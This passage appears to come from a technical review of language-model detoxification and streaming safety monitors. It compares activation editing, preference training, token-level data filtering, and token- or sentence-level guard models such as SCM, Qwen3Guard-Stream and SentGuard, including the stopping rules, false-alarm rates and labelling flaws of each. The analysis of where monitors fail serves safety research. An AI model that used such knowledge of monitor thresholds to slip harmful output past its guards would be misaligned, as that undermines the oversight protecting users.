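Here v is the average difference between the head's outputs for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, σ is the standard deviation along that direction, and α is the strength of the shift. The method selects which heads to shift but applies the same shift at every token.

The table shows average toxicity for Llama 3 8B with 36 edited heads. The first two test sets contain paraphrased pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

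| Test set | Untreated | ITI | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ToxiGen | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| From Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |

Both methods clearly reduce toxicity, but the advantage of the causal ranking is small. The abstract's figure of up to 5.34 percent more reduction than the baselines matches a difference of 0.053 on the 0-to-1 scale for Qwen 7B on ParaDetox. For Llama on the same dataset, the difference is 0.015, less than the reported uncertainty of either score. Two human raters judged 60 outputs and gave average toxicity scores of 0.240 for the untreated model, 0.203 for ITI and 0.184 for CausalDetox. The gap between the two methods equals about one output in 60.

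A local version computes the shift from training examples that resemble the current input. It lowered toxicity on the ToxiGen pairs only from 0.183 to 0.173 and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. It also has to search for similar examples for every input.

Strong edits caused the same kind of collapse as in GPT-2. Editing 72 heads at twice the strength brought Llama's toxicity on ParaDetox to 0.01, but its fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2. The researchers also fine-tuned 18 heads so that the model would not need the shift while generating text. This permanent change reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen pairs from 0.250 to 0.220, less than half the effect of the live edit.

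### Detecting toxicity is not the same as producing it

*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) objects to a common way of choosing what to edit. Researchers often run toxic text through a model and look for neurons that respond to it. Such neurons may help the model recognise toxicity without making it write any, so silencing them could damage its understanding and leave the source of the toxic words in place.

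The objection applies to both activation-editing methods above. Goyal and colleagues found their features by feeding the model toxic words, and *CausalDetox* ranks heads by how well they predict the label of a given text. Both show that editing these parts reduces toxic output, so the parts do affect what the model writes, but they may not be the best ones to edit.

Shaik and colleagues' alternative, EigenShift, edits the output matrix W, which turns the final hidden state h into logits. Singular value decomposition splits W into separate directions:

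logits = Wh = Σ_i σ_i · (v_i · h) · u_i

The product v_i · h measures how far the hidden state points in direction i, u_i gives the effect of this direction on each token's logit, and σ_i scales that effect. Shaik and colleagues generate text with the model, use a classifier to find the toxic tokens, and take the hidden states from which the model predicted them. They look for directions whose average values are higher for toxic than for non-toxic text and reduce σ_i for the highest-ranked ones.

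Suppose one direction has v_i · h = 3 and σ_i = 2, and its u_i entry for "idiot" is 0.5. The direction then adds 3 to the logit of "idiot". Halving σ_i reduces this to 1.5, which cuts the word's odds relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 4.5.

A weakness of the ranking is that an arbitrary choice of sign can determine whether a direction ranks near the top or the bottom. Reversing the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves W unchanged but turns a positive difference between toxic and non-toxic text into a negative one.

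Shaik and colleagues compared EigenShift with AURA, which weakens neurons according to how well they detect toxicity. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic output, then perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Untreated | AURA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.1%; 6.2 | 3.6%; 19.3 | 4.7%; 9.8 |
| Mistral | 9.9%; 6.3 | 6.8%; 8.3 | 4.7%; 9.9 |
| Falcon | 9.7%; 9.0 | 2.9%; 10.3 | 3.2%; 9.3 |
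| MPT | 11.1%; 6.8 | 2.8%; 7.7 | 2.3%; 6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8%; 22.1 | 8.1%; 20.6 | 8.0%; 22.0 |

EigenShift is better on both measures only for MPT, and it does almost nothing for GPT-2 XL. A cruder method that sets the neurons that detect toxicity to zero removed all toxic output from Llama 2 but raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 43,000. This result fits the objection, but zeroing many neurons could ruin a model even if they had nothing to do with toxicity. Zeroing the same number of random neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

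EigenShift changes only the last step, so the hidden state for any given text stays the same. A classifier that reads toxicity from that state would work as well as before, and whatever made the state point towards a toxic word is still there.

### Does preference training remove toxicity?

In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about preference training. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. Its loss is

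−ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

where σ is now the logistic function, π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected continuations. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. It compares whole continuations, although developers can also weight single tokens, for instance by a monitor's scores.

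Each layer contains neurons, and neuron i adds a fixed vector v_i to the hidden state, multiplied by an activation m_i that depends on the text. Some of these vectors raise the logits of swearwords. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left those vectors almost unchanged in GPT-2 Medium. Instead, small changes in earlier layers made the corresponding neurons less active. On this account, the model still has the toxic vectors but bypasses them.

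Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested the explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If these neurons fully explained DPO's effect, this change should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

| Model | Untreated | Toxic neurons changed | DPO |
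|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium but only about 3 percent in Llama. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from tiny shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons push the hidden state less towards toxicity than before, and the rest push it more.

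Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO by shifting many activations at once according to how each neuron's vector relates to the toxic direction. This required no training and reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. However, it made Llama reproduce Wikipedia sentences less closely, lowering its score from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO.

The reply corrects the account of which neurons matter but supports the claim that DPO removes little. The neurons' vectors before training had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those after it, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This is a reason to intervene before a model learns to write toxic text.

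### Leaving tokens out of training

The older method is to remove toxic documents from the training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered C4, a large collection of web text, by Perspective score. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85 percent of the collection, while lowering the limit to 0.05 left only 22 percent. A filter this strict discards much harmless text along with the toxic text.

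Token-level filtering keeps the document and excludes only the unwanted tokens. A model normally learns by minimising a loss that adds up how badly it predicts each token. The filter multiplies each term by m_i, which is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other:

L = −Σ_i m_i · ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

If "silly" is unwanted in "he is a silly man", loss masking drops the term for predicting "silly" from the training loss. The model still reads the word when it learns to predict "man". Token removal drops the same term and also replaces "silly" with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees the word. Masking preserves the context, but the model can still learn something about what the masked word means.

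Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested both versions by removing medical knowledge rather than toxicity. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for their budget have too little dangerous knowledge to measure. They wanted to make models bad at medicine while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

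The researchers needed a label for every token. They took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder and marked tokens on which at least two were strongly active, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the language model's training data. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 against labels made in the same way.

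Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted medical text. Token removal left the largest models only as good at this as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token removal slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, although 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

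The loss of medical ability was fairly hard to reverse. Restoring it by further training took about 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from an already trained model.

Toxicity is probably harder to filter than medical content. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.89, while the best toxic-span detector at SemEval scored 0.71, though the two tests are not equivalent. Medical terms also usually stay medical in any context, but a word like "full" can be part of an insult in one sentence and harmless in the next.

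### Can a model avoid toxicity it has never learned?

A model that has read little toxic text may also be bad at recognising it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) summarises a study by Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering out toxic text made models less toxic but worse at identifying toxicity. Rathi and Radford cite this and later work by Li, Maini and their colleagues as evidence that such models are harder to train to respond properly to toxic queries.

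In medicine, they found the opposite for token removal. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

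Rathi and Radford argue that the two sets of findings are compatible. A model without medical training can refuse correctly by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That would not work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Their filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects within the filtered domain. Telling "you are an idiot" from "he called her an idiot" is a similarly fine distinction, so the good refusal results may not carry over to toxicity.

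Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, applied token-level training to toxicity. They added toxic text to the last stage of training for OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its original data for toxicity. About 5 percent of the 4 billion tokens in this stage came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter.

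They compared ordinary training on this mixture with two alternatives, loss masking and unlikelihood training. Unlikelihood training replaces the loss for a toxic token with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty therefore rises with p, from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 2.30 at p = 0.9. Under both alternatives, the model still reads the toxic tokens as context for later ones.

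Wang and colleagues measured how toxic the models' continuations were on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested whether a simple classifier could detect toxic comments from the models' hidden states. Ordinary training on the mixture produced the most toxic model. Compared with that model, those trained with masking or unlikelihood wrote much less toxic text, and their hidden states were better for detecting toxicity. The original OLMo, with no added Reddit text, was the least toxic, but its hidden states were the worst for detection.

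Token-level training therefore kept most of the benefit of including toxic text, with a small increase in toxic output. It did not make the model less toxic than leaving the text out. As a side effect, unlikelihood training gave higher perplexity on harmless Reddit text than masking did (17.9 versus 17.1), probably because the penalty also discouraged ordinary words that often appear in toxic posts.

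The labels in this experiment were coarser than the method allows. A classifier scored each sentence, and every token received its sentence's score, so "you", "are" and "an" counted as toxic along with "idiot". Wang and colleagues used finer labels only in a second experiment, where they masked the names of fictional authors in short biographical answers. The share of answers containing a name fell from 34 percent with ordinary training to 4 percent, while fully correct answers fell from 28 to 21 percent. The model often wrote "she" or "he" instead. A name is much easier to label than an insult, and a pronoun can usually replace it.

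## How does a monitor judge each token of an answer as it appears?

Training makes harmful text rarer but does not eliminate it, so companies often run a guard model beside a chatbot to check its answers. If the guard needs the complete answer, showing the words as the chatbot writes them lets readers see a harmful answer before the guard rejects it. Holding the words back until the check is finished makes every reader wait, including the many whose answers are harmless. A streaming monitor checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

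The monitors below score harmfulness, not just toxicity.

### Why guards for complete answers fail on unfinished ones

The simplest streaming monitor is an ordinary guard model that rescores the answer so far after every token. But such a model was trained only on complete answers, not on unfinished text such as "Your neighbour sounds like a".

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much accuracy a classifier trained on complete answers loses when it judges partial ones. They applied each classifier to every prefix of an answer and counted the answer as harmful once enough prefixes scored above a threshold. Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers. A classifier built on the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, had a macro F1 of 92.8 percent on complete answers and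 78.6 percent on prefixes.

Nearly all the classifier's errors on prefixes were false alarms. It caught 98.4 percent of the harmful answers but also stopped 36.8 percent of the benign ones. One reason is that it judges a complete answer once but a streamed answer at every token, and each judgment is another chance of a false alarm.

Another likely reason is that an answer's first words reveal little except its subject. In the researchers' dataset, almost all harmful answers respond to harmful prompts, but so do more than a third of the benign ones. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt would therefore catch 98.8 percent of the harmful answers and stop 37.5 percent of the benign ones, with a macro F1 of 78.3 percent. These figures nearly match the 7B classifier's results on prefixes. The match could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if the classifier judged the topic before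 there was enough of the answer to judge. Sorting the false alarms by type of prompt would test this.

The size of the drop also depends on the settings. Li and colleagues let the classifier wait for at most ten flagged prefixes, and the 7B version worked best at that limit, so a longer wait might have prevented some false alarms. The score of ModernBERT, a smaller model of a different design, dropped only from 96.4 to 93.2 percent.

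Better training cannot remove the difficulty entirely, because many prefixes are ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes another streaming guard, gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer shifts to directions for chemical synthesis after several paragraphs. A guard that stops such answers early will also block educational ones, but if it waits until the harm is clear, it may let the directions through.

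Most of the remedies change what the guard learns from. Some use token labels, which are described below. *SentGuard* (2026) uses labels for sentence prefixes, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses forecasts of later harm, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) works without token labels.

### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with answers, to train a monitor on single tokens. They took most of the answers from an existing safety dataset and generated more harmful ones with a model that had no safety training. A language model then split each answer into sentences and labelled each one harmful or harmless. Finally, a program marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless.

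Take the answer "Your neighbour sounds like a lazy selfish clown and his garden looks awful. Your roses sound lovely." If the first sentence is harmful, the program marks "neighbour", "sounds", "lazy", "selfish", "clown", "garden", "looks" and "awful". It leaves "your", "like", "a", "and" and "his" unmarked, along with the whole second sentence.

The researchers also tried two methods of finding the harmful words themselves. One marked tokens whose probability differed by at least 0.5 between a safety-trained model and its uncensored version. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless and marked the deleted words. The researchers inspected the results by hand and judged neither method reliable. Monitors trained on each set of labels had macro F1 scores of 89.9 percent for the probability method, 92.8 percent for deletion and 97.9 percent for parts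 of speech. But these scores measure only whether the monitor classified whole answers correctly, so they don't show which method marked the right words.

FineHarm probably makes the task look easier than it is. The researchers kept a benign answer only if the language model had labelled all its sentences harmless. Judging by the counts before and after, this step removed about 45 percent of the benign answers but only 9 percent of the harmful ones. Each benign answer it removed contained a sentence that looked harmful to the model, perhaps a quoted threat or a warning about a crime. These answers are the most likely to cause false alarms, and they are missing from the test set too. *HaloGuard 2.0* instead adds 106,043 corrective examples to its training data, because a guard trained on conventional data could rarely tell a legitimate answer on a sensitive subject from a harmful counterpart.

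The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) is a Qwen2.5 model that reads the prompt and then the answer as the chatbot writes it. Two small classifiers replace the layer that predicts the next token. The token scorer takes the hidden state at token i and outputs a score c_i between 0 and 1. The holistic scorer takes the hidden state at the last token and outputs a single score, c_hol, for the complete answer. The holistic scorer is used only in training and is meant to help the token scorer account for how answers end.

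The training loss has three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok compares each token's score with its FineHarm label, and L_hol compares c_hol with the label of the whole answer. The numbers α and β set the weight of each part. L_logic links the two scorers through the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If c_max is the highest token score in the answer,

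L_logic = −ln(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_max)

Suppose c_hol is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2. The expression in brackets is then 0.28, and the loss is 1.27. Raising the highest token score to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.20.

Li and colleagues also want every token in a benign answer to count as benign, but L_logic does not enforce this. For example, when c_hol is 0.1 and c_max is 0.9, the loss is only 0.01. L_logic can push token scores up but never down, so only L_tok can prevent false alarms. This may explain why the monitor raised frequent false alarms when Li and colleagues removed L_tok by setting α to 0. Without L_logic, the 7B monitor caught 92.4 percent of the harmful answers instead of 97.2 percent.

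### When should the monitor stop the answer?

SCM flags each token whose score reaches a threshold θ and stops the answer at the k-th flagged token. The 7B version uses θ = 0.7 and k = 4. With invented scores, the example would go like this:

| Word | Score | Flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Your" | 0.02 | 0 |
| "neighbour" | 0.10 | 0 |
| "sounds" | 0.15 | 0 |
| "like" | 0.08 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.12 | 0 |
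| "lazy" | 0.78 | 1 |
| "selfish" | 0.90 | 2 |
| "clown" | 0.97 | 3 |
| "and" | 0.30 | 3 |
| "his" | 0.35 | 3 |
| "garden" | 0.81 | 4: stop |

The monitor stops at "garden", after the reader has seen three insulting words. With k = 1 it would have stopped at "lazy".

As k rose from 1 to 10, precision on harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's services, where missing a harmful answer is worse than a false alarm, and a higher k for customer service, where false alarms annoy users.

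The right k also depends on answer length, because the count never resets. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless tokens, independently of one another. With k = 4, it would stop about 2 percent of harmless 100-token answers but about 74 percent of harmless 500-token answers. Real errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would weaken the effect, but a k chosen on short answers could still be too low for long ones.

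The table compares SCM with classifiers of the same size trained on complete answers.

| Qwen2.5 version | Classifier on complete answers | Same classifier on prefixes | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| 1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

At 0.5B and 1.5B, SCM nearly matches the classifier that reads the complete answer. It clearly beats that classifier only at 7B, where the classifier does worse than its much smaller versions, which suggests that its training went badly. The 19-point gain over the prefix classifier at 7B therefore probably overstates SCM's advantage, but SCM also gains 7 points at 0.5B and 10 at 1.5B.

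SCM read an average of 18 percent of a harmful answer before stopping it, which is about 75 words for a harmful answer of average length in FineHarm (416 words). It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10 percent of their tokens and more than 80 percent within the first 30 percent. These percentages also depend on where the harmful text begins, so they do not by themselves measure how quickly the monitor reacts. A monitor that stops an answer halfway through may have reacted at once if the first half was harmless.

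The 7B monitor wrongly stopped 2.3 percent of benign answers. About 44 percent of the answers in FineHarm are harmful, far more than in ordinary use. If only one answer in 100 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 70 percent of the answers it stopped would be benign.

### How Qwen3Guard-Stream finds the turning point

Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language-model team, released two guard models in three sizes. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges complete texts, and Qwen3Guard-Stream judges answers token by token. Both rate text as safe, controversial or unsafe, where controversial means that reasonable policies could differ. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

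Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with two classification heads on its last layer, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Each head transforms the hidden state h separately and outputs two sets of probabilities:

x = LayerNorm(W_pre · h),  severity = softmax(W_risk · x),  category = softmax(W_cat · x)

The categories include violence, self-harm and "unethical acts", which covers insults. The prompt head classifies the prompt once, at its end, and the answer head classifies the answer at every token. In the usual workflow Qwen describes, the prompt goes to the chatbot and the monitor at the same time, and the surrounding software can end the conversation before the answer starts.

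The monitor reads text in Qwen3's tokens. According to Qwen's model card, developers who use the monitor with a different chatbot should first convert the chatbot's answer into those tokens. The conversion may cause a short delay when the chatbot has written only part of a word.

To train the answer head, Qwen needed to know where each bad answer goes wrong. It started with answers already labelled unsafe or controversial and ran two tests on their prefixes:

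- Several language models complete the prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges each completed answer. The prefix fails if at least 85 percent of these rollouts are unsafe or controversial.
- A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next.

The rollouts estimate a forecast score, and the judge gives a prefix score. The rollouts alone would place the turning point too early, because some models continue even a harmless prefix with harmful text. The turning point is therefore the first token at which the prefix fails on both scores. That token and all later ones get the label of the complete answer, and the earlier ones count as safe.

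| Answer so far | Bad rollouts (invented) | Judge (invented) | Label of last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your neighbour sounds" | 45% | Safe | Safe |
| "… like a" | 90% | Safe | Safe |
| "… lazy" | 95% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "… selfish clown" | 98% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "… Your roses sound lovely." | Not needed | Not needed | Unsafe |

At the token "a", the rollouts already point to an insult, but the judge finds nothing wrong with the text so far. The labels are therefore conservative and never train the monitor to stop an answer before harmful words appear, even when the rollouts could have provided a warning.

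The stopping rule requires two flagged tokens in a row, so a single wrongly flagged token does not stop an answer. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of tokens, each independently, this rule would stop about 5 percent of harmless 500-token answers, compared with 74 percent under SCM's rule with k = 4.

### Results against the full-answer version

The table gives average F1 for the 8B models.

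| Test | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Answers in 17 languages | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| RTP-LX (multilingual prompts) | 85.0 | 82.7 |

Qwen describes the loss as about two points and attributes it to both the classification head and the limited context. The head seems to matter a good deal, because the streaming version still loses about two points on prompts, which both models read in full before judging. The smallest model loses far more on RTP-LX, dropping from 74.8 to 64.4.

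The averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each test, but an operator has to choose one in advance. The choice matters a lot for rude language. On English prompts from RTP-LX, the 8B monitor scores 92.6 in strict mode and 70.1 in loose mode, apparently because it rates many toxic prompts as merely controversial.

Human annotators agreed poorly on which token makes an answer unsafe, so the Qwen team tested the timing by sentence. Annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each answer, and the team discarded answers on which they disagreed. The monitor's first flag fell in the marked sentence in about 86 percent of the remaining 813 answers. This is a good result for a monitor that works without the rest of the answer. However, the test leaves out the most ambiguous cases and doesn't show whether the flag came before or after the harmful words within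 the sentence. The monitor also flagged unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67 percent of 569 samples that contained a model's reasoning before its answer.

Streaming also saves computation. If Qwen3Guard-Gen checks a 320-token answer after every 32 tokens and rereads it from the beginning each time, it processes 1,760 answer tokens in total, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes 320.

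The system doesn't have to end an answer when the monitor flags it. Qwen combined the monitor with CARE, a method that holds back the latest 40 tokens, discards them if the monitor flags them, and has the chatbot try again up to five times. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent according to a larger Qwen model, and from 64.7 to 95.7 percent according to WildGuard, a guard model from another team. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Only 210 of the 2,210 prompts were benign, so the test provides little evidence of how often the system would interrupt ordinary conversations.

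### Reading the chatbot's own hidden state

SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream are separate language models that have to process everything the chatbot writes. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a small classifier to the chatbot's own last hidden state. The paper reports that the classifier takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, while an 8B Llama model takes 48 milliseconds to generate one. However, developers need access to the hidden states and have to train a new classifier for each chatbot, although training took less than an hour for the Llama model.

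Each token starts training with the label of its whole prompt or answer, so "the" counts as unsafe in an unsafe answer. During training, the method builds a prototype for each class, a running average of the hidden states of the tokens it classifies most confidently. It shifts each token's label towards the class whose prototype is closer. If "the" starts at 1 (unsafe) and its hidden state is equally close to both prototypes, the new evidence is 0.5, and an update that weights it equally with the old label gives 0.75.

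Because the hidden state reflects the context, the classifier can treat the same word differently in different places. In one example, it flags "steal" in a user's request but not in an answer that calls stealing "not permissible".

Xuan and colleagues are among the few to test a monitor on individual tokens. Two annotators labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 prompts and answers, and ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7 percent. That is only 6.1 points above the score from flagging every token, because 65 percent of the tokens were unsafe. The annotators also marked every token after the first unsafe one in a sentence as unsafe, whereas the prototypes used in training are meant to label harmless words such as "the" as safe. ShieldHead could therefore lose points for labelling those words as its developers intended.

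### Do the labels mark the harmful tokens?

FineHarm gives each token the label of its sentence, leaving out function words, while Qwen3Guard labels each token by whether the answer has already turned unsafe. Neither scheme identifies which tokens make the answer harmful. The table applies both schemes to the example, assuming that the answer turns unsafe at "lazy".

| Words | FineHarm | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
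|---|---|---|
| "neighbour", "sounds" | Harmful | Safe |
| "lazy", "selfish", "clown" | Harmful | Unsafe |
| "and", "his" | Harmless | Unsafe |
| "garden", "looks" | Harmful | Unsafe |
| "Your roses sound lovely" | Harmless | Unsafe |

The two schemes disagree about many words, but neither distinguishes "clown" from "garden". An editor who deleted "garden" would leave the insult untouched.

The labels also determine what the scores mean. Li and colleagues call SCM's output a contribution score, but its training target is closer to a short-range forecast. FineHarm marks "neighbour" as harmful because of words that come later in the sentence. A monitor scoring "neighbour" hasn't seen those later words, so even a perfectly trained one could only estimate the probability that the sentence will turn out to be harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream's output is closer to a prefix score, since it estimates whether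 the text has already become unsafe.

The words at which a monitor stops cannot show that it has found the harm. SCM stops mostly at verbs and nouns, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But its training labels never mark function words, so it would stop mostly at verbs and nouns even if it hadn't learned which ones are harmful. Better evidence comes from an answer that condemns poaching, then continues with "However" and a guide to doing it. The monitor responded to "However", which FineHarm never marks, so it had apparently learned something about how such answers develop.

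For stopping an answer, these inaccuracies matter little, because a flag on "garden" works as well as one on "clown". They matter more if the scores decide which words a model should learn to avoid. Li and colleagues tried this in a small experiment with DPO, the preference training described earlier. They had SCM score every token of the rejected answers and replaced the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss, ln(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)), with a weighted sum:

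Σ_t s_t · ln(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here x is the prompt, y_t is token t of the rejected answer, y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and s_t is SCM's score for token t. If "clown" scores 0.9 and "his" scores 0.1, halving the probability of "clown" changes the sum nine times as much as halving the probability of "his".

An uncensored 8B Llama model was trained with ordinary and token-weighted DPO, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harmful ones.

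| Type of harm | Untreated | DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Pornography | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Insults | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Physical harm | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Crime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average of all eight types | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Token weighting has the better average, but most of its advantage comes from the emotional harm category. Without that category, the averages are 3.6 for ordinary DPO and 3.8 for token weighting. On physical harm, token weighting lost all of ordinary DPO's gain. It also scored slightly lower on helpfulness, 5.4 compared with 5.6.

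Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The scores seem to come from only about ten answers per category, and the two runs used different values for the setting that controls how far the model may move from the original. Another run that weighted every word in a harmful sentence equally would show whether the token scores made any difference.

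## Is it better to judge tokens, sentences or whole answers?

A guard can judge text after every token, at the end of each sentence, or only once the answer is complete. Larger units give it more context for each decision, but users then either read more harmful text before it acts or wait longer for harmless text to appear.

The table compares the three units for an answer of 600 tokens and 30 sentences, which a chatbot writes at 40 tokens per second.

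| | Every token | Every sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the guard can read | Everything so far, usually ending mid-sentence | Everything so far, ending with a full sentence | The complete answer |
| Decisions per answer | 600 | 30 | 1 |
| Text on screen at the first flag, without a buffer | Up to the flagged token | Up to the end of the flagged sentence | All of it |
| Delay with a buffer, ignoring the guard's own running time | 0.025 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 15 seconds |
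| Possible remedies | Choose another token, or stop | Rewrite the sentence, or stop | Rewrite or reject the answer |

A token monitor judges each token using all the text up to and including it, so at the end of a sentence it has the same text as a sentence monitor. But it also has to judge unfinished sentences such as "Our new manager is full of", where the next word could be "himself" or "ideas".

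### How do false alarms add up?

If a guard wrongly flags harmless text in 0.01 percent of its decisions and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. For the 600-token answer, this is 5.8 percent if the guard judges every token, 0.3 percent if it judges every sentence and 0.01 percent if it judges the whole answer once.

In practice, a monitor's errors within an answer are correlated, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. If a monitor misreads "kill" in an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program, it will probably still misread it at the next token. In the extreme case, a monitor is either right or wrong throughout an answer, and it stops 0.01 percent of harmless answers whether it judges tokens, sentences or whole answers.

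Errors also cluster in certain subjects. Suppose one harmless answer in 100 is about poisons, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of its decisions in those answers and none elsewhere. Its overall error rate is still 0.01 percent per decision. It would stop nearly all the answers about poisons if it decided at every token, or about 1 percent of all harmless answers. It would stop 26 percent of them if it decided at every sentence, or 0.26 percent of all harmless answers. The token monitor would therefore stop four times as many harmless answers as the sentence monitor, rather than 19 times as many.

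Correlated errors also weaken Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of requiring two flagged tokens in a row, because a monitor that wrongly flags "kill" will often flag the tokens after it too. If errors were independent, the rule would cut the 5.8 percent to about 0.0006 percent.

The calculation also uses the same error rate for every decision, although a complete sentence is probably easier to judge than half of one. A fair comparison therefore requires counting false alarms per answer on real text.

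### SentGuard's case for sentences

*SentGuard* (June 2026) argues that token monitors make unstable decisions and raise frequent false alarms because they act on fragments of meaning. Its guard checks an answer one chunk at a time. A buffer collects the chatbot's tokens until a punctuation mark ends the chunk. The guard then judges the whole answer so far while the chatbot writes the next chunk into the buffer. The user sees a chunk only after the guard has approved it.

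The researchers call these chunks sentences, but a chunk ends at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so "Your neighbour is kind, patient, and funny." would count as three. In their timing test, chunks averaged about 10 tokens.

Each check takes 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the chatbot takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next chunk, so the guard finishes first and only the last check adds delay. If the chatbot paused for each of the 16 checks in an average answer, the delay would be 576 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation that replayed finished answers.

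To train the guard, the researchers built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. It covers eight types of harm, including insults and other offensive language. For each harmful answer, the annotation marks the first sentence with evidence of harm. Prefixes that end before this sentence count as safe, while prefixes that end shortly after it count as unsafe, as does the full answer. The guard trains first on complete conversations, then on a mix of complete and partial ones.

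The researchers tested SentGuard on StreamSafe and four other datasets with three measures:

- Detection@K is the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags within the first K chunks.
- The mean first detection sentence is the average position of the first flag, counting only the answers that the guard flags at all.
- The streaming false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that the guard flags at least once.

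Averaged over the five datasets, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe ones. A chunk is often only part of a sentence, so "within two sentences" means within about 20 tokens.

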